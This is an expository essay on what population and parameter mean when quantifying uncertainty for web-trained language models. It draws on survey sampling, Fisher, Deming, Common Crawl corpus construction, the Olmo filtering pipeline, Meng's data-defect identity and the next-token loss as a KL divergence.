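# Uncertainty quantification and population parameters for large language models trained on web data

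## What a population parameter is, and why web-trained models raise the question

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics that attaches a margin of error, an interval or a probability to an estimate. It usually needs a population, the complete set of real or hypothetical units that a statement is about, and a population parameter, a number defined on that whole set, such as a mean or a proportion. A pollster can easily name both, but they are harder to name for large language models. Developers train these text-producing programs on enormous collections of documents, largely from the web, that nobody assembled by a sampling plan. If someone puts an interval or a probability on a model's output, it is not obvious which population the number refers to.

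At a town hall during the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference of statisticians, Harvard biostatistician Xihong Lin said that people often agree statisticians can help AI by accounting for uncertainty, but she asked how exactly they would do it. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records the discussion. Lin asked whether anyone wanted to draw inferences about the trillions of numbers inside a model, which often have no clear interpretation. If not, the inference would have to concern population parameters that are not explicitly part of the model. She then asked, without offering answers, "How do we even define a population" when the training data come from countless sources across the internet, and how such parameters could connect to the numbers in the model.

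The word "parameter" has two meanings. In machine learning it usually means a weight, one of the numbers adjusted during training. In statistics it means a fact about a population. Lin's question is about how the two relate, so "weight" refers here to the first and "parameter" to the second.

### The vocabulary, in one poll

Suppose a town has 20,000 registered voters and the council wants to know what share of them favour a new library. The voters are a finite population, because they exist and a clerk could list them. The share in favour is the parameter $p$. Say it is 0.53, though nobody knows that. A polling firm picks 400 names at random from the register, and 220 of them say yes. The 400 voters are the sample, and 220/400 = 0.55 is the estimate of $p$.

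The estimand is the exact quantity that the firm wants its estimate to approximate, which here is $p$. The separate term becomes useful when a councillor explains that she cares about next month's referendum. Her estimand is the share in favour among the people who will turn out, which is a parameter of a different population, one that has no register yet. The same 0.55 could be an estimate of either parameter, and the 400 answers don't determine which.

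Another draw of 400 names would have given another figure. Deming and Stuart, in *Sample Surveys*, an encyclopedia article, define this kind of error by an imaginary experiment. Write every voter's answer on a card, draw a sample, compute the estimate, put the cards back, and do it again 10,000 times or more. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates that pile up. Nobody has to carry this out, because a single random sample already contains enough information to approximate the result:

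$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{400}} \approx 0.025$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.55, from about 0.50 to 0.60. The 95% is the procedure's coverage, meaning how often its intervals contain the true value under repeated sampling. Any single interval either contains the true value, 0.53, or doesn't, but if 10,000 firms each ran this poll and computed an interval, about 9,500 of the intervals would contain it.

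All of this depends on the random numbers, which gave every voter the same 1-in-50 chance of entering the sample. If the firm had instead stopped 400 people outside the existing library, the formula would still have produced 0.025, but we could have learned very little about the town from the interval. Deming and Stuart state that inference applies only to the frame, the list or map from which the sample comes. No calculation can extend it from the frame to the population someone cares about, even after a complete census of the frame.

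At the same town hall, Lin gave the example of polygenic risk scores, which predict disease from a person's genotype. She said that 86% of the genome-wide studies of the past 20 years took place in European populations. The scores are about 50% as accurate in Asian populations as in European ones, and about 25% as accurate in African populations. Larger European samples would shrink the standard errors but leave most of that gap. She argued that bias matters much more than variance for big data. If she is right, the size of a web-scale collection is weak evidence that estimates from it are accurate.

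### Bolts in a box, bolts from a machine

The library poll concerns people who exist, but many statistical questions concern something less tangible. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example credited to W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who also wrote the survey half of the encyclopedia article. A manufacturer's machine makes bolts and packs them in boxes of 100. The manufacturer may ask how many bolts in a given box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average.

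Suppose an inspector opens one box of 100 bolts, tests them all and finds three bad ones. The defect rate for the box is exactly 3%, with no sampling uncertainty, because every bolt was tested. The same data give only an estimate of the defect rate for the machine that made the bolts, since the next box might hold one bad bolt or six. If each bolt is an independent draw with the same chance of a defect, three in 100 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5% for the machine's rate.

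The difference shows up in the algebra. With $N$ units in the population and $n$ in the sample, the standard error for a finite population is approximately

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)}$$

which falls to zero when $n = N$. For a question about the process, the $1/N$ has no business there, and the standard error for the machine stays at 1.7 percentage points however thoroughly the inspector goes through that one box. Statisticians call the imagined random process behind the existing units a superpopulation. Puts and colleagues define it as a probability distribution. In their account a finite population is just a set, with no probability attached.

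Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, held that the purpose of statistics is to reduce data, replacing more figures than anyone can grasp with a few quantities that keep the relevant information. The statistician constructs a hypothetical infinite population, treats the data as a random sample from it, and describes that population with relatively few parameters. In Fisher's example of a die, saying that a five has probability one-sixth means that exactly one-sixth of the throws would be fives in an infinite population of throws with the die in its original condition. It doesn't mean that one of any six throws will be a five, or exactly a million of any six million. A real die would wear out, but that doesn't matter because the population is hypothetical.

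Fisher argued that any set of independent measurements can truthfully be treated as a random sample of all the numbers that the same causal conditions would produce. This makes a population very easy to obtain, so he concluded that the assumption of randomness turns into a question that practical statisticians have to ask frequently: "Of what population is this a random sample?" His argument requires the measurements to be independent and to share their causes. Web text fits these conditions poorly, because pages often copy one another, and a tax form and a love poem have few causes in common.

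Three years later, in the preface to *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925), Fisher conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population "requires a more precise logical specification", though he had no doubt about its practical value. His 1922 safeguard was empirical. A statistician could propose any form of population that seemed suitable, provided a goodness-of-fit test could then show whether the data looked like a sample from it. That test is a routine calculation for a bell curve with two parameters, but it is much harder to say what the corresponding test would be for a population of all the documents people might have written.

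Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) classifies studies by the action that will follow from them. A study is enumerative if someone will act on the material in the frame itself, as when a buyer assays a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. A study is analytic if someone will act on the process to improve its later results, as when a farmer chooses between varieties of wheat. Deming distinguishes the two by asking whether a 100% sample would answer the question. Assaying all the ore would answer the buyer's question, within the limits of the assay method, but weighing all of last year's harvest would not establish which variety will yield more in future years.

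He had taken the idea further in *Some thoughts on statistical inference* (1941), written while he worked at the Bureau of the Census. He argued there that even a perfect census describes only one of many populations that the same social and economic causes might have produced, so for anyone who wants to generalise or predict, the census is a large sample.

The interval of 0.6% to 8.5% for the bolt machine seems less reliable than the arithmetic suggests, because it assumes that the machine behaves like a well-stirred bowl of numbered chips, a condition Deming called statistical control. The 1941 paper describes distribution theory as "nigh helpless" until someone has shown that this condition holds, and the criterion it cites requires at least 100 readings, which a single box only just supplies. In *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference*, Deming (1942) put problems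 about products that nobody has yet measured or perhaps even made in a separate class, and linked them to data that fail the criterion for randomness. By 1975 he held that no one can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because no one has data on future conditions.

His example was a railway hauling iron-ore pellets. Two years of tests had shown little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The finding was useful because the engineers and accountants were confident it would hold the next year. They were confident because they knew the railway, and statistical theory could not have given them that confidence.

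A superpopulation is therefore distinct from the future. A probability distribution can describe the machine as it ran while it made the box, but applying that distribution to next month's bolts requires the further assumption that nothing has changed. Puts and colleagues treat machine learning as inference about the machine rather than the box, since people build predictive models for cases they have not yet observed. They also trace drift, the decay of a model as the world moves away from its training data, to this use of models on new cases.

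### What training a language model produces

Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, argues that these systems are statistical models, because they depend so heavily on data and because their output is random. The mechanics are simple to state. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The capital of Australia is" it might assign 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.12 to "Sydney" and scatter the rest. The training program checks which token actually came next in the document and adjusts the weights so that this token would have received slightly more probability. It repeats the step over an immense amount of text. In symbols, it searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average of

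$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

as small as it can, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$.

This first and largest stage is pretraining, and the collected, filtered and weighted text used in it is the pretraining corpus. Suppose the documents were random draws from a fixed text distribution, meaning a probability distribution over documents. (Eric Xing, a computer scientist on the same panel as Lin, doubted that statisticians should rely so heavily on the notion of a distribution.) The 0.80 would then estimate a population parameter, the share of all passages beginning with those words that continue with "Canberra". This parameter describes what people write, so it is evidence about Australia's capital only to the extent that people write the truth.

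In post-training, developers train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards. If raters favour "Canberra", its probability may rise from 0.80 to 0.99 without any change in what people have written on the web. The number is still formally a probability, and the program still uses it to choose words, but it is no longer a straightforward estimate of a frequency in text.

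The finished model still computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, the software typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce two different answers.

The model's weights, which number from billions to nearly trillions by Su's count, are not population parameters. The town's $p$ is 0.53 whether or not anyone runs a poll, but a weight has no value until someone trains a network. Even then, the data don't determine a unique value for it, because an engineer can renumber the network's internal units, moving their weights with them, without changing any output probability. Puts and colleagues note more generally that training often has many equally good solutions, of which the fitted weights are one. A confidence interval for a single weight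 would therefore have no fixed population quantity to estimate, so Lin seems right to look for the estimand elsewhere.

Work on these models also often refers to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to chance, such as whether the next bolt will be defective when the machine's defect rate is known. Epistemic uncertainty is attributed to missing knowledge, such as not knowing the defect rate. Researchers dispute whether the two can be cleanly separated in a language model.

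### Four questions for a candidate population

Candidates for the units behind a language model's uncertainty have included web pages, possible documents, possible training runs, repeated answers, users' questions and people. Anyone who proposes one of these units has to answer the same four questions about it.

1. *What are the units?* Voters and bolts are easy. With text it is already unclear whether a copied page counts twice, and Lin asked whether text that a model generated should count as data at all.
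2. *What is the parameter?* There should be a number that someone could compute, at least in principle, if every unit were available. Fisher's criterion of consistency is a handy check here: apply the estimating formula to the whole population, and it should return the parameter exactly.
3. *What links the data to it?* In the poll, random numbers did. For the machine, it was the assumption of a stable process, which an engineer could investigate. Where there is neither a random draw nor a stable process, somebody has to state and defend another assumption.
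4. *What would show an estimate wrong?* The council can ask all 20,000 voters, and the manufacturer can keep the machine running. Deming held in 1941 that the margin in a statement like $x \pm \Delta x$ conveys knowledge only if it amounts to a prediction that someone could verify.

Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question and displays a confidence of 90%. If the population consists of repeated answers to that one question, we can check the figure by asking the question another thousand times and counting how often the same answer comes back. If it consists of answers to all the questions on which the system displays 90%, a doctor has to mark a large sample of them and see whether about nine in ten are correct. If it consists of passages of text, we have to search documents to see how often writers give that answer. The three results could easily be 99%, 70% and 40% without contradicting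 each other.

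## The web as a finite population, and the corpus as a sample of it

Of the possible populations, web pages look the most like voters on a town's register. Each page has an address, and only so many pages exist at any moment, so the share with some property is a definite number even if nobody can compute it. (The count is slightly less clear for a site that generates a calendar page for any date a visitor requests.) On this view, a pretraining corpus is a sample of the web, and figures computed from it are uncertain in the same way as poll results. Whether the comparison holds depends on how pages get into the corpus, and a few developers have published enough detail to trace a page's path into theirs.

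### How a page gets into a corpus

Suppose a bakery in Ohio has a web page about sourdough. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, usually has to fetch the page before a language model can be trained on it. Most open corpora, and the web text behind several commercial models, start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion addresses about once a month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe how the archive selects these addresses. The crawler works through a list of sites ranked by harmonic centrality, which is high for sites that others can reach in few links, and each site has a page budget. The bakery's page is therefore more likely to be crawled if the local newspaper links to the bakery's site. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that centrality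 varies with a site's language, so the ranking can affect the mix of languages in the archive even though language is not one of its criteria.

Paris and colleagues, who work for the archive, fitted its published counts with a model of two groups: a well-linked core that every crawl reaches, and a shell that each crawl reaches only in part. If the core is a fraction $\kappa$ of the population and each crawl covers a fraction $c$ of the shell, the core's share of a crawl is

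$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)c}$$

With invented values of $\kappa = 0.2$ and $c = 0.25$, a fifth of the population fills half of the crawl.

The bakery may also have blocked the crawler. Site owners do this in robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, and Common Crawl obeys it. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured the effect on 10,000 domains drawn at random from the public register of all 493,505 Slovak domains. Only 22.5% of them appeared in Common Crawl's snapshots from that summer. Sites that block its crawler made up 2.75% of the reachable sites missing from the snapshots, compared with 0.35% of those present. Default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies, rather than the site owners' own choices, produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one.

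Some developers also remove old captures of sites that refuse crawling today. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, estimates that this removes about 8% of the tokens in its English web data and 4% in its multilingual data. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) also reports a loss of 8% for FineWeb-Edu, a popular English corpus. The treatment of sites with no recorded preference can matter far more. For one collection of images and text, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that keeping only domains in a database of known robots.txt files would have discarded roughly 96% of the material, while dropping only the known refusals removed about 2%.

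Next, software must separate the bakery's text from the navigation menus and code around it. The choice of method affects how much text is left. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) obtained about 100 billion tokens per crawl with a simple method and 45 billion with a stricter one.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest account of the remaining steps. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024.

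| Step | Share removed | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on spam and adult-content blocklists | 0.9% | 252.6 billion captures |
| Very short or very long documents | 40.4% | 252.6 billion captures |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% | 252.6 billion captures |
| Heavy repetition inside the document | 12.5% | 252.6 billion captures |
| Nothing left after deleting boilerplate lines | 2.8% | 252.6 billion captures |
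| Not English, according to a classifier | 2.4% | 252.6 billion captures |
| Too many suspect sentences | 3.7% | 252.6 billion captures |
| Exact copies | 67% | 38.7 billion documents |
| Near copies | 23% | 12.8 billion documents |
| Repeated passages | 14% of the text | 9.8 billion documents |
| Lowest quality scores within each topic | 40% | 9.7 billion documents |

The order of the early filters affects how many documents each one removes, but not which documents survive. The English filter's share of the losses looks small because it ran late, but it removed about 11% of the documents that reached it. Much of the loss from removing duplicates is harmless, since the same page appears in many snapshots.

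These proportions are specific to one source and one set of rules. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) started from a Portuguese web archive. Text extraction removed 52% of the records that had passed the address filter, quality rules removed 56% of the remainder, and deduplication removed 80% of what was left. About 4 in 100 records remained before two more rounds of cutting.

If the sourdough page is still there, it enters training with a weight. The institute's quality classifier took its positive examples from collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations, so a page that explains how to feed a starter presumably scores better than one that lists opening hours. Within each of 24 topics, the average number of copies of a document at quality percentile $x$ follows a curve:

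$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0.4 \\ C\,(x-0.4)^p\, e^{\lambda (x-0.4)} & x \ge 0.4 \end{cases}$$

The constants differ by topic, with a cap of seven copies for the best material. The institute also weighted whole sources, choosing the mixture it predicted would do best on a set of test tasks, based on experiments with small models. These weights help determine the distribution the model learns. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, so each file appeared about three times on average. Ordinary web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. The 3.15 billion web documents in the final mix are at most one in 80 of the original captures.

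A later training stage of 100 billion tokens is even less like a sample of web pages, because much of its text never existed as a web page. By the labels in the institute's table, about 58% of the stage is synthetic text, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions and question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia.

### Known, unknown and zero chances

Survey statisticians can cope with very unequal treatment as long as they know each unit's inclusion probability, $\pi_i$, the chance that unit $i$ enters the sample. A voter with a 1-in-50 chance stands for 50 voters. To estimate the population total of some quantity $y$, they add up

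$$\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

which is right on average over repeated draws. The method has two conditions. Someone must know $\pi_i$ for every unit in the sample, and no unit in the population may have $\pi_i = 0$, because then nothing in the sample stands for it.

Most of what we know about how a web corpus was selected concerns the later weighting, not the crawl. The curve $w(x)$ is public, so anyone could undo that weighting for the documents it kept. But nobody knows the chance that the crawler would find the bakery's page, and this may not be a matter of chance at all, since it depends on whether the site's rank clears the threshold.

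Researchers can estimate average coverage. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) used the overlap between successive crawls of German academic websites to estimate that each crawl captures about 46% of the addresses it could reach. Ecologists use similar logic when they mark fish, release them and count how many turn up in the next net. The estimate assumes that every address is equally likely to be captured, and Paris and colleagues found that this assumption fails for both that archive and Common Crawl. Even a correct average wouldn't give $\pi_i$ for any particular page.

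Other pages have zero probability of entering the corpus. These include pages behind a login, pages on sites that block the crawler, and pages that no known page links to. For the Olmo web corpus, they also include almost all pages in Slovak or Portuguese. Reweighting the surviving documents cannot make them represent these pages.

Researchers can draw a proper sample from Common Crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew a probability sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and ran software on them that detects machine-written text. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval accounts for the detectors' mistakes but not for the gap between Common Crawl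 and the web, because the snapshots are the sampling frame and, by Deming and Stuart's rule, inference stops at the frame.

### Pages, tokens, authors or claims

The 24% is a share of pages, and it would change if the unit were domains or page views. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by how many important domains link to them. The top tier holds 0.001% of domains but 2.7% of pages, and 11.6% of those pages contained AI text. The bottom tier holds 90% of domains and about two-fifths of pages, and 27.5% of those pages contained AI text. An average over domains would depend almost entirely on bottom-tier sites, such as those of hairdressers and roofing contractors, while an average over page views would presumably depend much more on the top tier.

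The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose exactly 100 web pages name the capital of Australia. A marketing firm has put the same 200-token page, which says Sydney, on 60 sites. Ten geography teachers have each written four different pages of 1,500 tokens, all of which say Canberra. The share for Sydney is 60% of pages, 17% of tokens, 9% of authors (one of eleven), 2.4% of distinct texts (one of 41) and 50% of distinct claims (one of two).

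A model learns from every occurrence of a text, including copies. If every page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is ..." once, a model that fitted the raw pages perfectly would give Sydney a probability of 60%. After Olmo-style deduplication, the probability would be 2.4%. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, treats copying as an indirect sign of quality and gives a weight of 3 to a text with 2 to 5 duplicates, 5 to one with up to 100, and 10 to one with more than 1,000. Sydney would then have 5 parts in 45, or 11%. All three figures are legitimate finite-population parameters. The web itself doesn't determine which is correct, and developers choose a weighting mainly to improve test scores.

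### Is everything ever written a population?

One way round these difficulties is to take a larger population. Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, define an "ideal corpus" as the set of all words and sequences of words that anyone has used to communicate effectively up to a given time $t_0$. People have spoken and written for a limited time, so this set is finite. The probability of the next word is then a ratio of two counts $C$ in the ideal corpus:

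$$P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_1, \dots, w_n)}{C(w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})}$$

Multiplying such ratios gives the probability of a whole sentence. Kim and Kang conclude that this true probability is learnable in principle, because a machine with access to the whole set could find it by counting.

The definition supplies a parameter that someone could compute if every unit were available. It works well for "The capital of Australia is", which people have written very many times, but much less well for a 200-word email that a user pastes into a chatbot. If nobody has written that email before, both counts are zero and the ratio is undefined. If it occurred exactly once, the word that followed has a probability of 1. Kim and Kang restrict their result to sentences that people have already used. They set aside the probability of an arbitrary sequence, which they call the Markov question,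 and leave to future research the approximations that real systems use. But most long prompts are new sequences, so the ideal corpus is least useful for much of what people ask of language models.

*Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) rejects a bolder claim, that developers already have the whole population. An anonymous reviewer had argued that training sets are so large that they are not samples but "the entire data universe". Rogers replies that this would be true only if that universe contained all human speech and writing. It doesn't, and she hopes it never will, because collecting everything anyone says raises ethical, legal and practical problems. The training data is therefore a sample, and she argues that no increase in size would make it representative, because people differ in their access to technology and in their ability to defend their privacy and copyright,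 and because platforms such as Facebook keep huge volumes of conversation inaccessible to outsiders.

Rogers seems clearly right about the population of all language. The reviewer could instead choose a smaller population, such as everything that a crawler may lawfully fetch, but the coverage figures above suggest that the corpora don't contain all of that either.

### What linguists mean by a representative corpus

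The linguist Douglas Biber pointed out in 1993, in *Representativeness in Corpus Design*, that a corpus in true proportion to what people produce would be about 90% conversation, and so of little use to someone studying how legal prose differs from sports reporting. He recommended that corpus builders first list the kinds of text in the population and then sample within each kind. A "representative" corpus can therefore mean one that matches the population's proportions or covers its variety, and a single corpus rarely does both. The Olmo mixture somewhat resembles Biber's design, but it relies on test scores instead of a theory of text types.

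In their 2003 introduction to a journal issue on the web as a corpus, Adam Kilgarriff and Gregory Grefenstette conceded that the web represents only itself. They added that other corpora don't represent anything else either, in any well-understood sense. Part of the difficulty is defining the population of language. A newspaper article might count once, because one person wrote it, or a million times, because a million people read it.

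Many researchers accepted the web as a sample because of its size. In *Identification of Pleonastic It Using the Web*, Li, Musilek and colleagues (2014) used search-engine queries to decide whether "it" in a sentence refers to anything. They reasoned that the web is a large enough sample for its statistics to indicate what a speaker means. Their system did about as well as human readers, so the web was evidently good enough for that task.

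In *How Random Is a Corpus?* (2006), Stefan Evert addressed the problem of units by comparing a language to a library and a corpus to a selection of its books. Even a random selection of books does not give a random sample of words, because an author who has used a word once tends to use it again. Suppose "sourdough" appears 1,000 times in a corpus, 50 times on each of 20 pages. If the occurrences were independent, the count would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, or 3%. With the page as the unit, the standard error is about $50\sqrt{20} \approx 224$, or 22%.

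### Meng's identity

A government agency once asked Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician, whether to trust a 5% survey or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. He answered in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) with a short piece of algebra that applies to any dataset, however it was collected.

Number the pages of the web from 1 to $N$. Let $R_i$ be 1 if page $i$ is in the corpus and 0 if it isn't, and let $G_i$ be the outcome of interest, say 1 if the page contains AI text and 0 otherwise. The corpus holds $n$ pages, a fraction $f = n/N$. Write $E$ for a plain average over all $N$ pages. The average outcome in the corpus is then $E(RG)/E(R)$, and the population average is $E(G)$. Their difference is

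$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)\,E(G)}{E(R)} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a fraction $f$ of units is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting gives

$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across the population between being in the corpus and having the outcome, and $\sigma_G$ is the outcome's standard deviation. The derivation does not require documents to be included at random. It also extends to corpora with repeated documents if $R$ is replaced with the number of copies $W$, and the middle factor then becomes the standard deviation of $W$ divided by its mean.

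To express the damage as a sample size, set the squared error equal to the variance of a simple random sample of $m$ pages, roughly $\sigma_G^2/m$. The result is

$$m \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If the web has 10 billion pages, the corpus contains a billion of them, and the correlation is 0.01, then $m \approx 0.111/0.0001 \approx 1{,}100$, so the billion pages give about the same accuracy as 1,100 random ones. For a proportion near one half, $\sigma_G = 0.5$ and the error is $0.01 \times 3 \times 0.5$, or 1.5 percentage points. The textbook standard error for a billion pages is about 0.0016 points, so the usual 95% interval would miss the true value by hundreds of times its width.

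In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that pages with the property had a 10.3% chance of inclusion and the others 9.7%. That difference is small, but the correlation is much larger than under random sampling, where $\rho$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00001 here. Gathering more pages reduces the error slowly. With half the web and the same correlation, the error is still half a percentage point, and five billion pages give an estimate only as accurate as 10,000 random pages would.

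Elections provide the clearest evidence that correlations of this size occur, because the vote count later shows the true answer. In a large academic survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would have given an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 randomly sampled voters. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on the same survey series for 2024 and found a correlation of −0.0030 among people who had voted. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as one from 19 random respondents, and the 88 in Wyoming about as accurate as one from 17. Those two state figures come from unweighted data and include respondents who didn't vote, so they probably overstate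 the loss of accuracy.

Vaccination surveys show the same effect. *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains how Bradley and colleagues treated official vaccination counts as the truth and used them to calculate each survey's correlation. The largest survey in their study, with about 250,000 respondents a week, overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A careful panel of about 1,000 people came much closer.

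All of these calculations needed the true population average from a source outside the sample. The correlation $\rho$ cannot be computed from the sample alone, because every unit in the sample has $R = 1$. The web has no equivalent of an election result to supply the true average, so for most outcomes nobody can compute $\rho$. A value for one outcome also would not carry over to another, because each outcome has its own correlation with inclusion.

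The Slovak register is a rare exception. In Lawenda's random sample, 4.30% of reachable sites had opted out of AI training, against 2.94% of those that also appeared in Common Crawl. Putting these figures into the identity gives a correlation of about −0.04 between opting out and appearing in Common Crawl, so the roughly 99,000 reachable Slovak sites in the snapshots estimate the opt-out rate about as accurately as a random sample of 220. This is an unfavourable case, because blocking Common Crawl's crawler is one way of opting out and also keeps a site out of the corpus. For opt-outs that don't name that crawler, the correlation is about +0.02 and could be due to chance. The corpus may be excellent for many questions and poor for others, and there is little way to tell which without an outside benchmark.

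### If the corpus is the whole population

If the population is defined as the corpus rather than the wider web, then $f = 1$ and the error in Meng's identity is zero. A program can calculate the share of documents that mention Canberra by counting them all. There is no sampling error to put into an interval, though measurement may still be imperfect, since software that looks for AI text makes mistakes even when it reads every page.

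Social scientists face this problem with data on every country or all fifty US states. Richard Berk, Bruce Western and Robert Weiss called such datasets apparent populations in a 1995 article, and researchers disagree about what a standard error could mean for them. Deming's answer was that even a census is a sample of what the same causes might have produced, which gives the standard error a meaning. Berk and the statistician David Freedman later objected that inferences to an imaginary population are imaginary too, unless someone can describe a real process and show that it behaves like random sampling. The objection has some force for web text, because developers can describe their pipelines in detail but very little in them is random.

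Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge describe another source of uncertainty in a 2020 paper, *Sampling-Based versus Design-Based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*. They point out that even when the data cover every unit, some questions concern outcomes that nobody observed. Lawenda found that 60.3% of the Czech shops on one e-commerce platform carry a line refusing AI training, which the platform adds by default. That figure has no sampling error as a description of the listed shops. But it leaves uncertain how many would carry the line if the platform had left the setting blank, because we observe only one of each shop's two possible outcomes.

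Suppose the platform had switched the default on for a random 5,000 of its 10,000 shops, and 60% of those carried the line afterwards, against 1% of the rest. The estimated effect is 59 points. Another random split would have put different shops in each half, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points even though every shop is in the data. The exact variance is

$$\frac{S_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{S_0^2}{N_0} - \frac{S_\tau^2}{N}$$

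where $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ are the variances of the outcomes with and without the default, $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the sizes of the two halves, and $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the effect from shop to shop. Nobody can estimate the last term directly, because no shop reveals both outcomes. The usual formula leaves it out, so it tends to overstate the uncertainty.

This design-based reasoning gives an interval a clear meaning when the question is about causes and someone knows how the causes were distributed. It doesn't do so for an interval around a descriptive quantity, such as the probability of 0.80 that a model assigns to "Canberra". If the corpus is the whole population, the matching parameter is a ratio of counts, and the only open question is how closely the model reproduces it.

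## The idea of a random process that produces text

If the corpus is the whole population, the probability of the next word is a ratio of counts, which is undefined for a prompt that nobody has written before. Most theory about language models avoids this problem with a superpopulation. It assumes that a random process produces documents and that the corpus consists of independent draws from it. The text distribution $P^*$ is the probability law of that process. It assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, including strings that nobody has written yet, so the next word in a new email also has a probability.

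*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats each block of training text as an independent draw from $P^*$, but this is only approximately true. The training software joins articles into one long stream and cuts it into blocks of, for example, 4,096 tokens, so neighbouring blocks often come from the same article. Aboulalaâ describes $P^*$ as the law of a passage picked at random from all the text produced in a language. Read literally, this describes a finite population, and every new passage would have probability zero. The theory needs the stronger assumption of a fixed law that could go on producing text indefinitely. A high probability under this law means that a passage is typical, not necessarily that it is correct.

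### What next-token training minimises

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the process produces "Canberra" with probability 0.8 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2. A model gives Canberra a probability $q$ and Sydney the rest. Its expected loss in this context is

$$-0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log (1-q)$$

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.592 for $q = 0.6$, 0.500 for $q = 0.8$ and 0.929 for $q = 0.99$. The minimum is at exactly $q = 0.8$, so a model minimizes the loss by matching the frequency. A model that always gave the more common word a probability close to 1 would have a higher loss.

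The same holds for whole documents. Write $P_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a document $x$, and write $E_{P^*}$ for an average over documents drawn from $P^*$. Adding and subtracting $\log P^*(x)$ splits the expected loss in two:

$$E_{P^*}[-\log P_\theta(x)] = \underbrace{E_{P^*}[-\log P^*(x)]}_{H(P^*)} + \underbrace{E_{P^*}\!\left[\log \frac{P^*(x)}{P_\theta(x)}\right]}_{D(P^* \| P_\theta)}$$

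The first term is the entropy of the text distribution, which measures how unpredictable its documents are. It doesn't depend on the weights, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $P^*$ to the model, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions agree. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising the divergence. In the Canberra example, the entropy is 0.500, and the divergence adds 0.092 for a model with $q = 0.6$.

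A document's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence also breaks up token by token:

$$D(P^* \| P_\theta) = \sum_t E_{P^*}\Big[ D\big(P^*(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Each context is weighted by its frequency, so an error after a common phrase counts more than the same error after a rare one.

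Developers have only the corpus, so they average over its $N$ documents rather than over $P^*$. This average is the loss they compute. Choosing weights to minimise it is maximum likelihood, the method Fisher named in his 1922 paper.

Usually no setting of the weights reproduces $P^*$ exactly. The best that training can then aim for is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta D(P^* \| P_\theta)$$

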